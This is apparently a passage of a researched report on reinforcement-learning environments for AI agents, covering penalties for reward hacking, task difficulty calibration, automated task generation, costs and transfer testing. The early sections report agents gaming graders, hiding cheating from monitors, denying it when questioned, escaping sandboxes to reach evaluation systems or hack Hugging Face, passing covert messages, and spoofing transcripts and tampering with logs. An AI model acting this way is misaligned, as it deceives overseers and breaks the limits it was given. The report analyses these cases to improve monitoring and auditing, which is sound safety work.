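Repairing an environment that an agent has exploited is uncontroversial, but taking away the agent's reward is controversial. Suppose 3 of 8 attempts pass and one of the three is a confirmed hack. Xiaomi's method calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's own reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. Before the correction, the average is 0.375, so the hack has an advantage of +0.625. After the hack's reward is changed to 0, the average falls to 0.25 and the hack's advantage becomes −0.25, the same as for any other failure, so training makes the hack less likely instead of more likely. This calculation leaves out later adjustments for the quality of the solutions.

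METR objects that a penalty applies only to cheating the monitor detects, so it also rewards the model for hiding what it does. METR cites experiments in which strong training pressure led models to evade the monitor rather than stop cheating. It would prefer to use detected cheating to find and fix flaws in the scoring code, without penalizing the model.

How serious this is depends partly on how hard the task is. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 10% of concealed cheating, and every cheat it misses gets the full reward. Open cheating then gets the reward 10% of the time and concealed cheating 90%. If honest work succeeds 95% of the time, it is still the agent's best strategy. But if honest work succeeds only 2% of the time, concealed cheating gets the reward 45 times as often. Penalties are therefore riskiest on hard tasks. Models may also be most likely to cheat on these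 tasks, since results from one benchmark in Rogero's survey show that models that don't hack standard tasks may hack harder versions.

The argument for penalties is that without them, training reinforces every successful hack until someone repairs the environment. Rogero cites work by Alibaba's Qwen team, which found that monitoring and penalizing specific hacking patterns reduces hacking but doesn't eliminate it. Xiaomi's low rate fits this finding, but the rate would also be low if the remaining hacks had become harder to detect. Similarly, METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was obvious enough for OpenAI to catch. It could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.

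Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor that reads it can often spot a plan to cheat. But if the monitor's verdict on the reasoning affects the reward, the model can learn to disguise its reasoning and keep cheating. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's practice of not training against the written reasoning.

But the reasoning isn't a reliable record even without that pressure. In one benchmark that Rogero cites, 72% of hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, while AISI found that models often wrote nothing about the cheating action. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, the models didn't consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

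Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a compromise in which the company paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks and built a classifier to monitor them, modifying the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Another safeguard is to keep one detector out of training. If the detector that affects rewards finds less cheating but the other one does not, the model has probably learned to hide its cheating.

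### When agents leave the test

Agents sometimes look for ways to cheat outside the environment. In one AISI evaluation, a configuration mistake made the task impossible. The model tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems through an outside service and set off a security alert, though it did no damage. Anthropic has since added a deliberately unsolvable cybersecurity task to its pre-release tests.

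A much larger case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August, draws on six days that two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent at OpenAI. The researcher, Greenblatt (2026), says in a summary that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours, they had a cheat that worked across the whole benchmark, and they then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 700 took part in the attack, apparently to find out how the scorer worked.

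OpenAI gave its own account at a security conference that August. As Rogero reports it, the company's models had been exploiting an internal system for more than two months, at first to pass messages to one another, and OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed. It removed the agents' access, fixed the vulnerabilities and continued training. But the fixes didn't change what the models had already learned, and within days the agents had found another way to communicate through the same system.

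The incident also exposed a weakness in audits that rely on reading transcripts of attempts. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, and Greenblatt says that the agents tried to tamper with logs. An auditor therefore needs a record of each attempt, stored where the agent can't edit it.

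## Setting the difficulty and mix of tasks

A task that is too easy or too hard can be useless for training, even if its environment is faithful and its grader is sound. A model training with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward, so the designer needs to know how often a group of attempts at a task will include both successes and failures.

### The chance of a mixed group

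Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. All n attempts succeed with probability pⁿ, and all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. That leaves:

chance of a mixed group = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a pass rate of 2%, all attempts in a group of eight fail 85% of the time (0.98^8), so only about 15% of groups contain both successes and failures. With 64 attempts per group, about 73% do.

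| Pass rate | Mixed groups, 8 attempts | Mixed groups, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 98% | 15% | 73% |

*DRIFT* (2026) defines medium difficulty as the range in which at least 80% of groups are mixed. With eight attempts, that means pass rates between about 18% and 82%.

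The formula applies to the pass rate of a single task, not to the average across a pool. If a model always solves half the tasks in a pool and never solves the other half, the average pass rate is 50%, but no group contains both successes and failures.

Long tasks can have very low pass rates. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses a simple model in which an agent must choose correctly at every step. An agent that is right 90% of the time completes 35% of 10-step tasks but only 0.5% of 50-step tasks. With groups of eight attempts, it would need about 25 groups on average to get its first success at a 50-step task. Real agents can often recover from a mistake, so their chances are better.

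Designers can make such a task easier without replacing it. In *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), the model receives the beginning of a reference solution and completes the rest, with a longer beginning for harder problems. An office task could similarly start with half the expense form filled in. Partial credit, like that in the grader for the Lisbon trip, can also help.

Mixed groups are less useful when successes are rare. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that updates are then noisy, because the model learns what success looks like from only one or two examples. If successes and failures are equally varied, the noise in comparing them is proportional to 1/k + 1/(n − k), where k is the number of successes and n is the number of attempts. For 64 attempts, this is about 16 times as high with one success as with 32.

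*sGPO* (2026) nevertheless recommends about 1/p attempts per task, where p is the pass rate. This gives one success on average, and further successes take more computing time and add less. At a pass rate of 2%, the recommendation is 50 attempts, although 36% of such groups would still contain no success. The better approach depends on whether noise or the computing time for attempts is the bigger problem.

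### Rules of thumb from the industry

Several people Barber and Denain interviewed for their January 2026 article want each task to have a minimum pass rate of around 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. The second rule is easy to apply but imprecise. In 64 attempts, a task with a true pass rate of 2% has a 27% chance of no successes, and a task with a true pass rate of 0.5% has the same chance of at least one. A team that permanently deletes every task with no successes will lose many useful ones.

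Interviewees also wanted a spread of difficulties. One suggested including tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the 0% tasks may become learnable after some training. A task might be ready to retire once its pass rate reaches around 70%.

Once a model passes a task 70% of the time, it has less left to gain from that task, so its attempts may be better used on a harder one. This is a better argument for retiring the task than the mixed-group formula, which doesn't explain the 70% figure. With eight attempts, 94% of groups are mixed at that pass rate, compared with 34% at a 5% pass rate. If no harder tasks are available, there's little reason to stop at 70%.

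### Hard tasks and impossible tasks

If a model never passes a task, the designer has to decide whether to save the task for later or repair it. Running more attempts helps with this decision only slowly. Zero successes in 64 attempts is consistent with a true pass rate as high as 4.6%, at 95% confidence, and a task with a 2% pass rate needs about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

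Running a reference solution shows that the grader can pass an attempt, but whoever wrote the solution may have used information or commands that the agent doesn't have. A better test is a blind solve, in which another person attempts the task with the same instruction and controls as the agent, without seeing the solution. One founder told Barber and Denain that a task with a 0% pass rate may be infeasible unless somebody has completed it this way.

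A stronger model can help show whether the tasks a weaker model fails are possible. *SCALECUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trains computer-use agents on automatically generated tasks, tested two models on 150 of these tasks. A small Qwen model passed 12.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 52.6%, which means that many of the tasks the small model failed were possible. Sonnet's failures are harder to interpret, because a task might be too difficult for it, impossible, or badly graded.

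The grading could well be wrong here. When human experts checked 160 attempts, they agreed with the graders on 82.5%. The graders had rejected 17 of 117 successful attempts and accepted 11 of 43 failures.

A grader that wrongly accepts failed attempts can also make an impossible task look merely hard. If it accepts 3% of failures, an impossible task has an 86% chance of being passed at least once in 64 attempts, which would meet the industry's minimum. For tasks with very low pass rates, someone should read the accepted attempts before the task is used in training.

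### Choosing game levels automatically

Pass rates change during training, so a fixed selection of tasks soon becomes outdated. Game researchers have developed several ways to update it automatically.

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, use the agent's own predictions. Many game agents estimate how much reward they will still earn from each state. If an agent always fails a level, it learns to predict failure accurately, and if it always succeeds, it learns to predict success. Its errors tend to be largest on levels it has only partly learned. Prioritized level replay (PLR) scores each level by the average size of these errors in the latest attempt, ranks the levels and chooses which one to replay with this rule:

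chance of replaying a level = (1 − ρ) × score share + ρ × staleness share

The score share is larger for levels near the top of the ranking, and the staleness share grows with the time since the agent last played the level. Suppose three levels have score shares of 55%, 27% and 18%, and the agent last played them 1, 3 and 16 attempts ago. Their staleness shares are 5%, 15% and 80%. With ρ = 0.1, the chances of picking each level are about 50%, 26% and 24%, so the third level comes up more often than it would based on score alone.

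On Procgen, with 200 training levels per game, PLR raised the average normalized score on unseen levels by 28% compared with choosing levels uniformly at random. The improvement was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games. PLR raised the score in BigFish from 3.7 to 10.9 but left the score in Maze at 5.5. In a separate maze environment, agents trained with PLR on 6,000 levels did better than agents trained on levels drawn uniformly from about 4 billion.

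Regret-based environment design can also create new levels. Regret is the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent gets. Simpler methods reward a level-building program when the agent fails, so the program learns to build impossible levels. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduces PAIRED to avoid this problem. PAIRED adds a second agent and rewards the builder for the difference between the two agents' results. If the second agent gets a reward of 0.8 and the first gets 0.3, the builder gets 0.5. If neither agent can solve a level, or both always can, the builder gets nothing.

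Agents trained with PAIRED solved a human-designed maze called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and another called Maze in 18%. Agents trained on levels from a builder rewarded simply for their failures solved the two mazes in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random levels solved neither.

Later methods combined regret with replay. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) modified PLR so that the agent minimizes its worst-case regret if training reaches an equilibrium. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduced ACCEL, which makes small changes to high-regret levels instead of relying on new random ones. ACCEL's agents solved nearly all of a set of held-out mazes, compared with less than 80% for PLR.

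But these methods can only estimate regret, because nobody knows the best possible result on every level. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested two common estimates in a robot-navigation simulator and found that they tracked the agent's success rate instead of how much it could learn. As a result, the agent spent much of its training on levels it had already mastered.

Their alternative, Sampling For Learnability, scores a level by p(1 − p). This is half the chance that two attempts produce one success and one failure, since 1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p). With the default settings, the agent plays 5,000 random levels, and the method keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. Training then uses equal numbers of these levels and new random ones until the next selection.

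In the single-robot version of the simulator, this method's average success rate was about the same as that of PLR, ACCEL and random selection. But when Rutherford and colleagues tested each agent on the solvable levels where it did worst, agents trained with their method did better. Choosing levels by the agent's failure rate worked about as well as their method when every level was solvable, but did badly when some weren't, because it favoured impossible levels.

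### Frontier Sampling for computer use

A fast simulator makes it practical to play thousands of levels just to measure their difficulty. But an attempt in Lv and colleagues' computer-use environment takes nine minutes on average, so their Frontier Sampling method, published in July 2026, updates its difficulty estimates from the attempts that training already makes.

The method keeps a running pass rate for each task, with a weight of 80% on the old estimate and 20% on the latest group. If the estimate is 50% and all eight new attempts succeed, it rises to 60%. The method then gives each task a sampling weight:

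weight = exp(−(estimated pass rate − 0.5)² / (2 × 0.25²))

A task's weight is 1 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.73 at 70% and 0.16 at 2%. For a batch of 32 tasks, the 96 tasks with the highest weights become candidates. About 80% of the batch comes from these candidates, chosen according to weight, and the other 20% is a uniform random sample of the remaining tasks.

The full system scored 68.7% on OSWorld, compared with 63.7% without Frontier Sampling. The reported variation between test runs is under one point, though this doesn't show how much the result would change if training were repeated. Lv and colleagues also compared Frontier Sampling with uniform sampling, a fixed easy-to-hard curriculum and a method that filters out uninformative groups. They show only that Frontier Sampling had higher rewards than these during training, so it's unclear how much better it would do on OSWorld.

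The random 20% matters because the estimate for a task changes only when the agent attempts it. In a pool of 3,000 tasks, the agent would attempt a given task outside the 96 candidates about once every 450 training steps. If the task's estimate were 0% and the agent had since learned to pass it half the time, a single new group would raise the estimate only to about 10%. A task could therefore stay outside the candidates long after it had become useful.

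### Crowding, forgetting and loss of variety

A pool can have a good range of pass rates and still contain too much of one kind of task. Mathematics tasks are cheap to produce because they need no complex environment, but one founder told Barber and Denain that training on them doesn't transfer as well to other capabilities. If a pool has 9,000 mathematics tasks and 1,000 office tasks, uniform sampling uses 90% of attempts on mathematics. Frontier Sampling wouldn't necessarily change this, because its weights depend only on pass rates. The designer can instead set a share for each domain and adjust difficulty within it.

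After a task such as making pivot tables is retired, the agent may get worse at it while learning something else, and nobody will notice if the task never comes back. The staleness rule in PLR makes the agent return to old levels, and Jiang and colleagues found gains only when they used both staleness and scores. They introduced the rule to keep the scores up to date, so this is only indirect evidence about forgetting. One precaution is to retest a sample of retired tasks regularly and put any whose pass rate has dropped back into training.

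A model can also lose alternative ways of solving a task. Suppose eight attempts at a spreadsheet task include four successes using menus and one using a formula. GRPO gives each success the same advantage, so the menu method gets four times as much reinforcement. Over many updates, the formula method may disappear even if it always worked. The pass rate would keep rising, but the agent would have no alternative in a program with different menus. In *DeepSeekMath*, training improved the majority answer but not the chance of at least one correct answer among several attempts, which is consistent with this narrowing. Designers can check for it by counting the different methods among successful attempts.

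### Difficulty and generality

Difficulty calibration saves attempts and can improve performance on unfamiliar tasks of the same kind. PLR improved performance on new Procgen levels, and PAIRED's agents learned to solve human-designed mazes. But both tests used the same games as training. The OSWorld result has a similar limitation, because Lv and colleagues generated training tasks for all ten of the benchmark's application categories. Their five-point gain is evidence that better sampling helps with familiar software, but it doesn't show whether it helps with software the agent has never used.

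A pass rate also doesn't measure what an agent would learn from a task. An agent may fail half its attempts at one task because it misreads small buttons, and half its attempts at another because it plans badly. Frontier Sampling treats these tasks as equally useful, although the second might improve performance in other programs more. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that draw on common skills, as well as a range of difficulties.

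Calibrating difficulty is probably most useful when the pool of tasks is already varied. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), from DeepMind, describes an agent trained in a version of XLand with over 10^40 possible tasks. Most randomly chosen tasks were likely to be too easy or too hard, so the researchers selected tasks near the limit of the agent's ability, using either PLR or a filter that compared the agent with one that did nothing. The trained agent could work out the rules of unfamiliar XLand tasks within minutes. DeepMind attributes this to combining diverse tasks, a network with a large memory and automatic task selection. The selection methods could only choose from the kinds of task that XLand already contained.

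## Producing environments and tasks in quantity

Each OSWorld task took almost five person-hours to create. At that rate, a training pool of 32,000 tasks would take 78 people a year. Laboratories get pools of this size by paying companies that organize many task writers, or by having AI agents write the tasks.

### Who builds environments, and what limits them

Many environments come from startups that specialize in them. Data companies such as Mercor, Surge AI, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mostly human-labelled data, now sell environments too. Barber and Denain found that the data companies' main advantage is a large supply of contractors, which lets them staff a project faster than a laboratory could hire.

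Laboratories also have their own teams, which saves them the supplier's margin and keeps their training priorities secret. Cursor can turn data from its coding tool's users into tasks. Software companies know their own products best, and some partner with laboratories, as Benchling does with Anthropic on biology. Barber and Denain think these partnerships often involve building environments or tasks, but they don't know the details. Amazon, by contrast, blocks most AI agents from its site and has sued Perplexity over its shopping agent.

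Interviewees said that quality control was harder than finding experts. One founder called maintaining quality while scaling "the number one bottleneck", and another said this problem kept the company from earning more. A fault in a task may not show up until an agent attempts it. Someone also has to check that contractors aren't just letting a language model do the work. A laboratory researcher complained that most people have an AI write a clone full of bugs, which is useless for training.

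Companies that sell environments charge partly for quality, so they have a reason to say it is scarce. But researchers on the buying side said much the same.

### A budget for 1,000 tasks

A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, according to a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Barber and Denain cite. One interviewee put a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. Tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, and a few complex software tasks cost $20,000. Suppose a laboratory buys five clones with 200 tasks each and then trains a model on all 1,000 tasks, using Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 in computing per task:

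| Item | Simple clones, cheap tasks | Complex clones, expensive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Five clones | $100,000 | $1,500,000 |
| 1,000 tasks | $200,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Training compute | $2,400,000 | $2,400,000 |
| Total | $2,700,000 | $5,900,000 |

In the cheap version, 89% of the money goes on computing, so buying cheaper tasks can raise the cost of each working task. Leaving out the clones, a $200 task costs $2,600 with its computing, and a $2,000 task costs $4,400. If 90% of the $2,000 tasks work, each working one costs about $4,900. The $200 tasks cost less per working task only if more than 53% of them work. In practice, a trial batch would catch some of the faulty tasks before they used their full share of the computing.

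This argument depends on the $2,400 figure, which is uncertain. jsd, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, explains how Mechanize calculated it. A task comes up five times, and the model makes 64 attempts each time. Each attempt uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, which costs $7.50, so the total is 64 × 5 × $7.50 = $2,400.

In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a hard software task costs only $10 to $1,000, assuming 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog thinks this is 10 to 100 times too low, because a lab would want about 10,000 attempts.

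Published training runs are closer to Greenblatt's numbers. Wang and colleagues trained on 10,858 computer-use tasks, with settings that imply about 190 attempts per task. A full run with their larger model took 61,440 GPU-hours, or 5.7 per task, which is about $17 per task at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger model in *MiMo-V2.6*. At $2,400 per task, the 1,568 tasks used in a single step of that training would have cost $3.8 million.

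Mechanize's estimate may still be right for very long tasks and the largest models. But if computing costs $17 per task, the tasks themselves would cost far more than the computing, and a laboratory could afford to discard many cheap tasks.

### Selling the same environment twice

Once a vendor has built an environment, selling it to another customer costs almost nothing. Laboratories pay four to five times as much for exclusive access, so 1,000 tasks at $200 each would cost $800,000 to $1 million instead of $200,000.

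ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, reported in November 2026 that American companies were selling Chinese laboratories roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data, only part of which was environments. It found at least nine such companies, including AfterQuery, which reportedly gets half of its $100 million in annual recurring revenue from Chinese customers. By contrast, Forbes put China's share of Mercor's revenue at 2% in the second quarter of 2026. Some of the evidence comes from an anonymous source at a Chinese laboratory.

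According to ChinaTalk, Chinese laboratories have bought the same environments as OpenAI and Anthropic because they know these are good, which saves them from wasting computing time on faulty ones. Even an exclusive contract doesn't fully keep competitors from benefiting, because the vendor can use what it learned to build something similar for them. ChinaTalk is most concerned about environments for sensitive fields, since practice at coding can also make a model better at hacking.

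It is unclear how much a laboratory saves by buying a proven environment. ChinaTalk cites a study in which attempts took up more than 70% of the time in reinforcement learning, but at Xiaomi they made up 44% of the cost. The laboratory still has to run attempts in the environment it buys, so it saves only the ones it would have wasted on bad environments.

### How agents build a task

CUA-GYM (Wang et al., May 2026) uses AI agents for nearly all of the work of producing environments and tasks. A task might be to format a column of prices in a spreadsheet as euros with two decimals.

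1. A language model writes the instruction and lists the files and data that the task needs. To cover each application evenly, it works through a tree of the application's features, which has 147 end points for the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc. Instructions that are too similar to earlier ones go back for rewriting.
2. The Orchestrator, an agent that manages the process, starts two virtual machines. Another agent, the Generator, writes a script that creates the unformatted workbook on one machine and a script that creates the finished workbook on the other.
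3. The Discriminator, an agent that can't see the Generator's scripts, writes the grader. It works from the instruction and can inspect the state of both machines. For this task, its grader might read the number format of every cell in the column.
4. The Orchestrator checks that both scripts run and that the grader gives 0 to the starting state and 1 to the finished one. A scan also looks for forbidden shortcuts in the grader, such as giving credit just because a file exists. If anything fails, the agents revise their work, for up to five rounds.
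5. Models from several different families vote on the task, looking for problems such as unclear instructions and graders that are easy to cheat. The task needs a strict majority.
6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts the task. The grader scores each attempt, and so does a separate model that looks at the final screenshot. If the two disagree too often, the task goes back for repair. If both reject every attempt, the pipeline drops the task. It also drops some of the tasks that look trivial.

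The Generator and the Discriminator are separate because an agent that both builds the finished state and writes the grader tends to write one that checks how it built that state. For example, its script might save the finished workbook under a new name, and its grader might look for that name. An agent that formatted the column correctly but saved the original file would fail.

Separating them doesn't help if the mistake is in the instruction or the file of advice about the application, because they both read these. The file for LibreOffice Calc lists 12 pitfalls from earlier failures. One is that a common programming library reads a formula as text, so a grader checking for a total of 500 might find "=SUM(A1:A10)" instead.

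The vote removed about 3,100 tasks and the trial runs removed another 1,278, leaving 32,112. Together they rejected about 12% of the tasks that had passed step 4. The trial runs remove tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 never solves, so they probably discard some that are possible but too hard for it, and a stronger model might have learned the most from those.

### How agents build a clone

The tasks cover 110 environments, 94 of which are clones of web applications. Wang and colleagues used US government data on occupations and Anthropic's data on which software people use to choose which applications to clone.

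Three agents build each clone. A planning agent reads documentation, collects screenshots and writes a specification of the features, layout and data. A developer agent writes the application. A testing agent then opens it in a browser, tries every control on the list and reports any faults to the developer. They repeat this until the tester finds no serious faults. Clones that never reach that point stay out of the collection until a person reviews them. The median clone has about 5,700 lines of code and 14 pages.

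Having a separate tester should avoid some of the problems of a builder checking its own work. But the tester compares the clone with the specification and the screenshots, so it could miss a feature that appears in neither.

### What the tasks achieved

Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen models on about a third of the tasks. They then tested the models on OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of OSWorld, and on WebArena, whose sites were not in the training set.

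| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller (35 billion parameters) | OSWorld-Verified | 54.5% | 62.1% |
| Larger (397 billion parameters) | OSWorld-Verified | 62.2% | 72.6% |
| Smaller | WebArena | 40.8% | 44.5% |
| Larger | WebArena | 54.0% | 56.0% |

Before the reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues also trained the models to imitate 3,578 successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6. This imitation training doesn't seem to explain the smaller model's gain on OSWorld-Verified, because the model scored only about 53% after it. They ran each of their largest experiments once, so a gain as small as the larger model's two points on WebArena could be chance.

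When the researchers trained the smaller model on sets of about 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, the largest set gave the highest score, with no sign of levelling off.

They also tested whether it helps to have more environments. This would have been too expensive with reinforcement learning, so they trained models to imitate successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Environments | Attempts per environment | Total attempts |
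|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 80 | 38 | 3,000 |
| 80 | 75 | 6,000 |

Increasing the number of environments from 10 to 80, with the same number of attempts, improved the OSWorld-Verified score modestly. Doubling the attempts in the 80 environments to 6,000 improved it much more. Wang and colleagues conclude that more attempts can't replace a variety of environments, but they didn't test 6,000 attempts in 10 environments, which might have worked as well as 6,000 in 80. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence for their conclusion, and it doesn't show how either change would affect reinforcement learning.

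### Making many tasks and keeping a few

Lv and colleagues produced over 24,000 verifiable tasks for SCALECUA and kept nearly 3,000 of them for reinforcement learning. In their system, one agent proposes a task and its grader, a second checks both for ambiguities and faulty logic, and a third tries out the task in a running copy of the software. With the full system, 94.5% of graders ran without errors, compared with only 62.3% without the second agent.

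The system also makes tasks from a model's earlier attempts. If the model failed a task, the system finds the step where the model first went wrong and splits the task into easier ones. If the model succeeded at several similar tasks, such as three edits to the same spreadsheet, the system combines them into a harder one. Adding these tasks raised the OSWorld score from 64.6% to 68.7%.

Lv and colleagues' pipeline kept about one task in eight, while Wang and colleagues' kept almost nine in ten of those that reached the vote. These rates can't be used to compare the quality of the tasks each pipeline generated, because the two pipelines start counting at different points and Lv and colleagues also selected tasks to suit the model they were training.

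An accepted task in SCALECUA cost about $1. Even if all 24,000 tasks cost that much, the total is only about $8 for each task kept for training, compared with at least $200 for a typical task from a vendor. Some of the price difference reflects lower quality. In the audit by human experts, SCALECUA's graders were wrong on more than one in six attempts.

### Tasks from existing code

Software projects are a good source of tasks because many already have tests. According to Wang and colleagues, *SWE-smith* adds bugs to working code. For example, it might make a function that converts dates mix up the day and the month. Some tests that used to pass now fail, and the agent has to make them pass again. *R2E-Gym* instead creates tasks from the history of real changes to a project.

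Xiaomi combines several methods. One starts from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. The task begins with the code as it was before the change, and the grader runs tests that fail on that code and pass after the change. If nobody wrote a clear description of the problem, a language model writes one from the fix, leaving out details that would give away the solution.

Most code has no such record of bugs and fixes. Xiaomi therefore also uses *CodeMidas*, in which agents pick something that existing code does, describe how it behaves from the outside and turn the description into a task. This needs no bug reports or pull requests, so it works on many more projects. According to ChinaTalk, vendors spend huge amounts on companies' code repositories, which contain real bugs and the engineers' fixes.

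For cybersecurity, Xiaomi uses OSS-Fuzz, a collection of tens of thousands of confirmed bugs. The agent has to write an input that triggers a particular bug. Complex programs can crash in dozens of ways, so the grader checks that the type of error and its location in the code match the original crash report. This check takes little compute and gives the same result every time. Xiaomi found that model judges could change their verdicts on the same input.

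### Will more environments keep improving models?

Some people expect AI progress to speed up sharply once laboratories have enough good environments. They think laboratories have already scaled up the computing power they use for reinforcement learning but wasted much of it on bad environments, so most of the benefit is still to come.

Greenblatt argued against this in September 2025. He thinks better environments already caused a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so laboratories need further improvements just to keep the same pace. In his view, steady trends in AI consist of many advances that each look like a breakthrough to the people working on them. Companies that put more effort into environments also have to take it from other work that was probably almost as useful.

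He expects better environments to account for a substantial part of progress over the following year or two, but doubts they will cause a sudden acceleration. He calculates that $1 billion, which a large AI company could afford, would buy a million environments at $1,000 each.

In a reply to Greenblatt, Vladimir Nesov argues that the benefits may only be delayed. Anthropic took about a year and a half to catch up with OpenAI's early chatbots, and Google took more than two years. If reinforcement learning takes as long to master, companies would start doing it well in 2026 or 2027.

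Another commenter on *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* doubts that existing trends already reflect all the available improvements, because AI companies are short of people and can't test every idea. Barber and Denain's interviews partly support this, since they suggest companies would use more good tasks if they could get them. A third commenter pointed out that the METR time-horizon trend Greenblatt relies on was noisy and covered only about two years.

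The two sides also disagree about what happens when AI systems build environments themselves. A commenter thinks this could let AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. Greenblatt expected AI help to increase gradually, and guessed that AI systems would be able to build high-quality environments mostly on their own in about three years. CUA-GYM and SCALECUA appeared within a year of his post. SCALECUA's graders are often wrong, so whether the two count as the environments he predicted depends on what "high-quality" means.

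Their results don't show an acceleration either. Wang and colleagues' larger model scored 72.6% on OSWorld-Verified, nearly matching the 72.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had provided its examples and filtered its tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 78.7%. The tasks helped a weaker model catch up, but we can't tell from these scores whether such tasks would improve the strongest models.

Wang and colleagues report that in two projects on software tasks, *SWE-smith* and *SWE-Gym*, scores rose with the logarithm of the number of tasks, so each doubling added about the same number of points. If each doubling adds two points and each task costs $1,000, going from 10,000 to 20,000 tasks would add two points for $10 million. The next two points would cost $20 million, and the two after that would cost $40 million. Steady progress would then require spending to grow exponentially, which fits Greenblatt's view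 that trends continue because companies keep putting in more effort.

At SCALECUA's $8 per task, the same three doublings would cost $80,000, $160,000 and $320,000, excluding compute for training. Automation could make many more doublings affordable, but they would help only if agents can keep inventing tasks that teach a model something new. Another 10,000 spreadsheet-formatting tasks would probably teach it much less than the first 10,000.

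## Testing whether trained skill carries over to new environments

A developer who has trained an agent on thousands of spreadsheet tasks can test it in an accounting program it was not trained on. The result is easy to misread if nobody tested the agent in that program before training, or if the program is nearly a copy of the spreadsheet.

### How to design the test

The developer first divides the environments, as well as the tasks, into a training set and a test set. New levels of a Procgen game don't meet this standard, because the rules and controls stay the same. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the stricter split as one in which the training and test sets share no environments. A rival company's clone of a spreadsheet program used in training would still count as new under this definition, so closely related environments should go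 in the same set.

For a training environment A and a held-out environment B, the quantity of interest is:

transfer from A to B = score on B after training on A − score on B before training

The score before training matters because language models can do many tasks without practice. If an agent passes 40% of accounting tasks after spreadsheet training but passed 38% before, the transfer is only 2 percentage points. The harness, the instructions and the maximum number of turns should be the same in both tests.

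Training results also depend on chance, so the developer should repeat the training with different random seeds. Suppose three runs change the accounting score by +6, −3 and +3 points. The average change is +2 points, but the standard error is about 2.6, so the true effect could easily be zero. With only one of these runs, the developer might have confidently concluded that training helped, or that it hurt.

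The developer should report results for each held-out environment, because an average can hide serious losses. A gain of 15 points in one program and a loss of 13 in another average to +1, but someone who uses only the second program gets worse results. The developer should also decide in advance when to stop training, because choosing the version of the model that does best in the held-out environments would be a way of training on them. Liu and colleagues avoid this by averaging the last four saved versions from each of three runs.

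### Training in one of five environments

Xi and colleagues tested two Qwen models, with 3 billion (3B) and 7 billion (7B) parameters, in five environments: WebShop (an online store), TextCraft (a crafting game), ALFWorld (household chores), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine) and BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world). They trained a separate copy of each model in each environment, then tested every copy in all five. The table shows the changes in the 7B model's scores, in percentage points.

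| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** | −3.2 |

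The average gain in held-out environments was 3.4 points, and 5 of the 20 held-out scores fell. Every model trained elsewhere improved on BabyAI, and excluding BabyAI from the test environments lowers the average gain to 1.7 points. Xi and colleagues think that skill transfers easily to BabyAI and TextCraft because they require little background knowledge. Transfer to ALFWorld is harder partly because it returns "Nothing happens" after every invalid action, which doesn't help the agent correct its mistake.

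Training on SearchQA raised the model's WebShop score by 18.5 points, plausibly because it learned to write better search queries. In an example that Xi and colleagues examined, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search box and got irrelevant products, while the trained model searched for the key details and found the right item.

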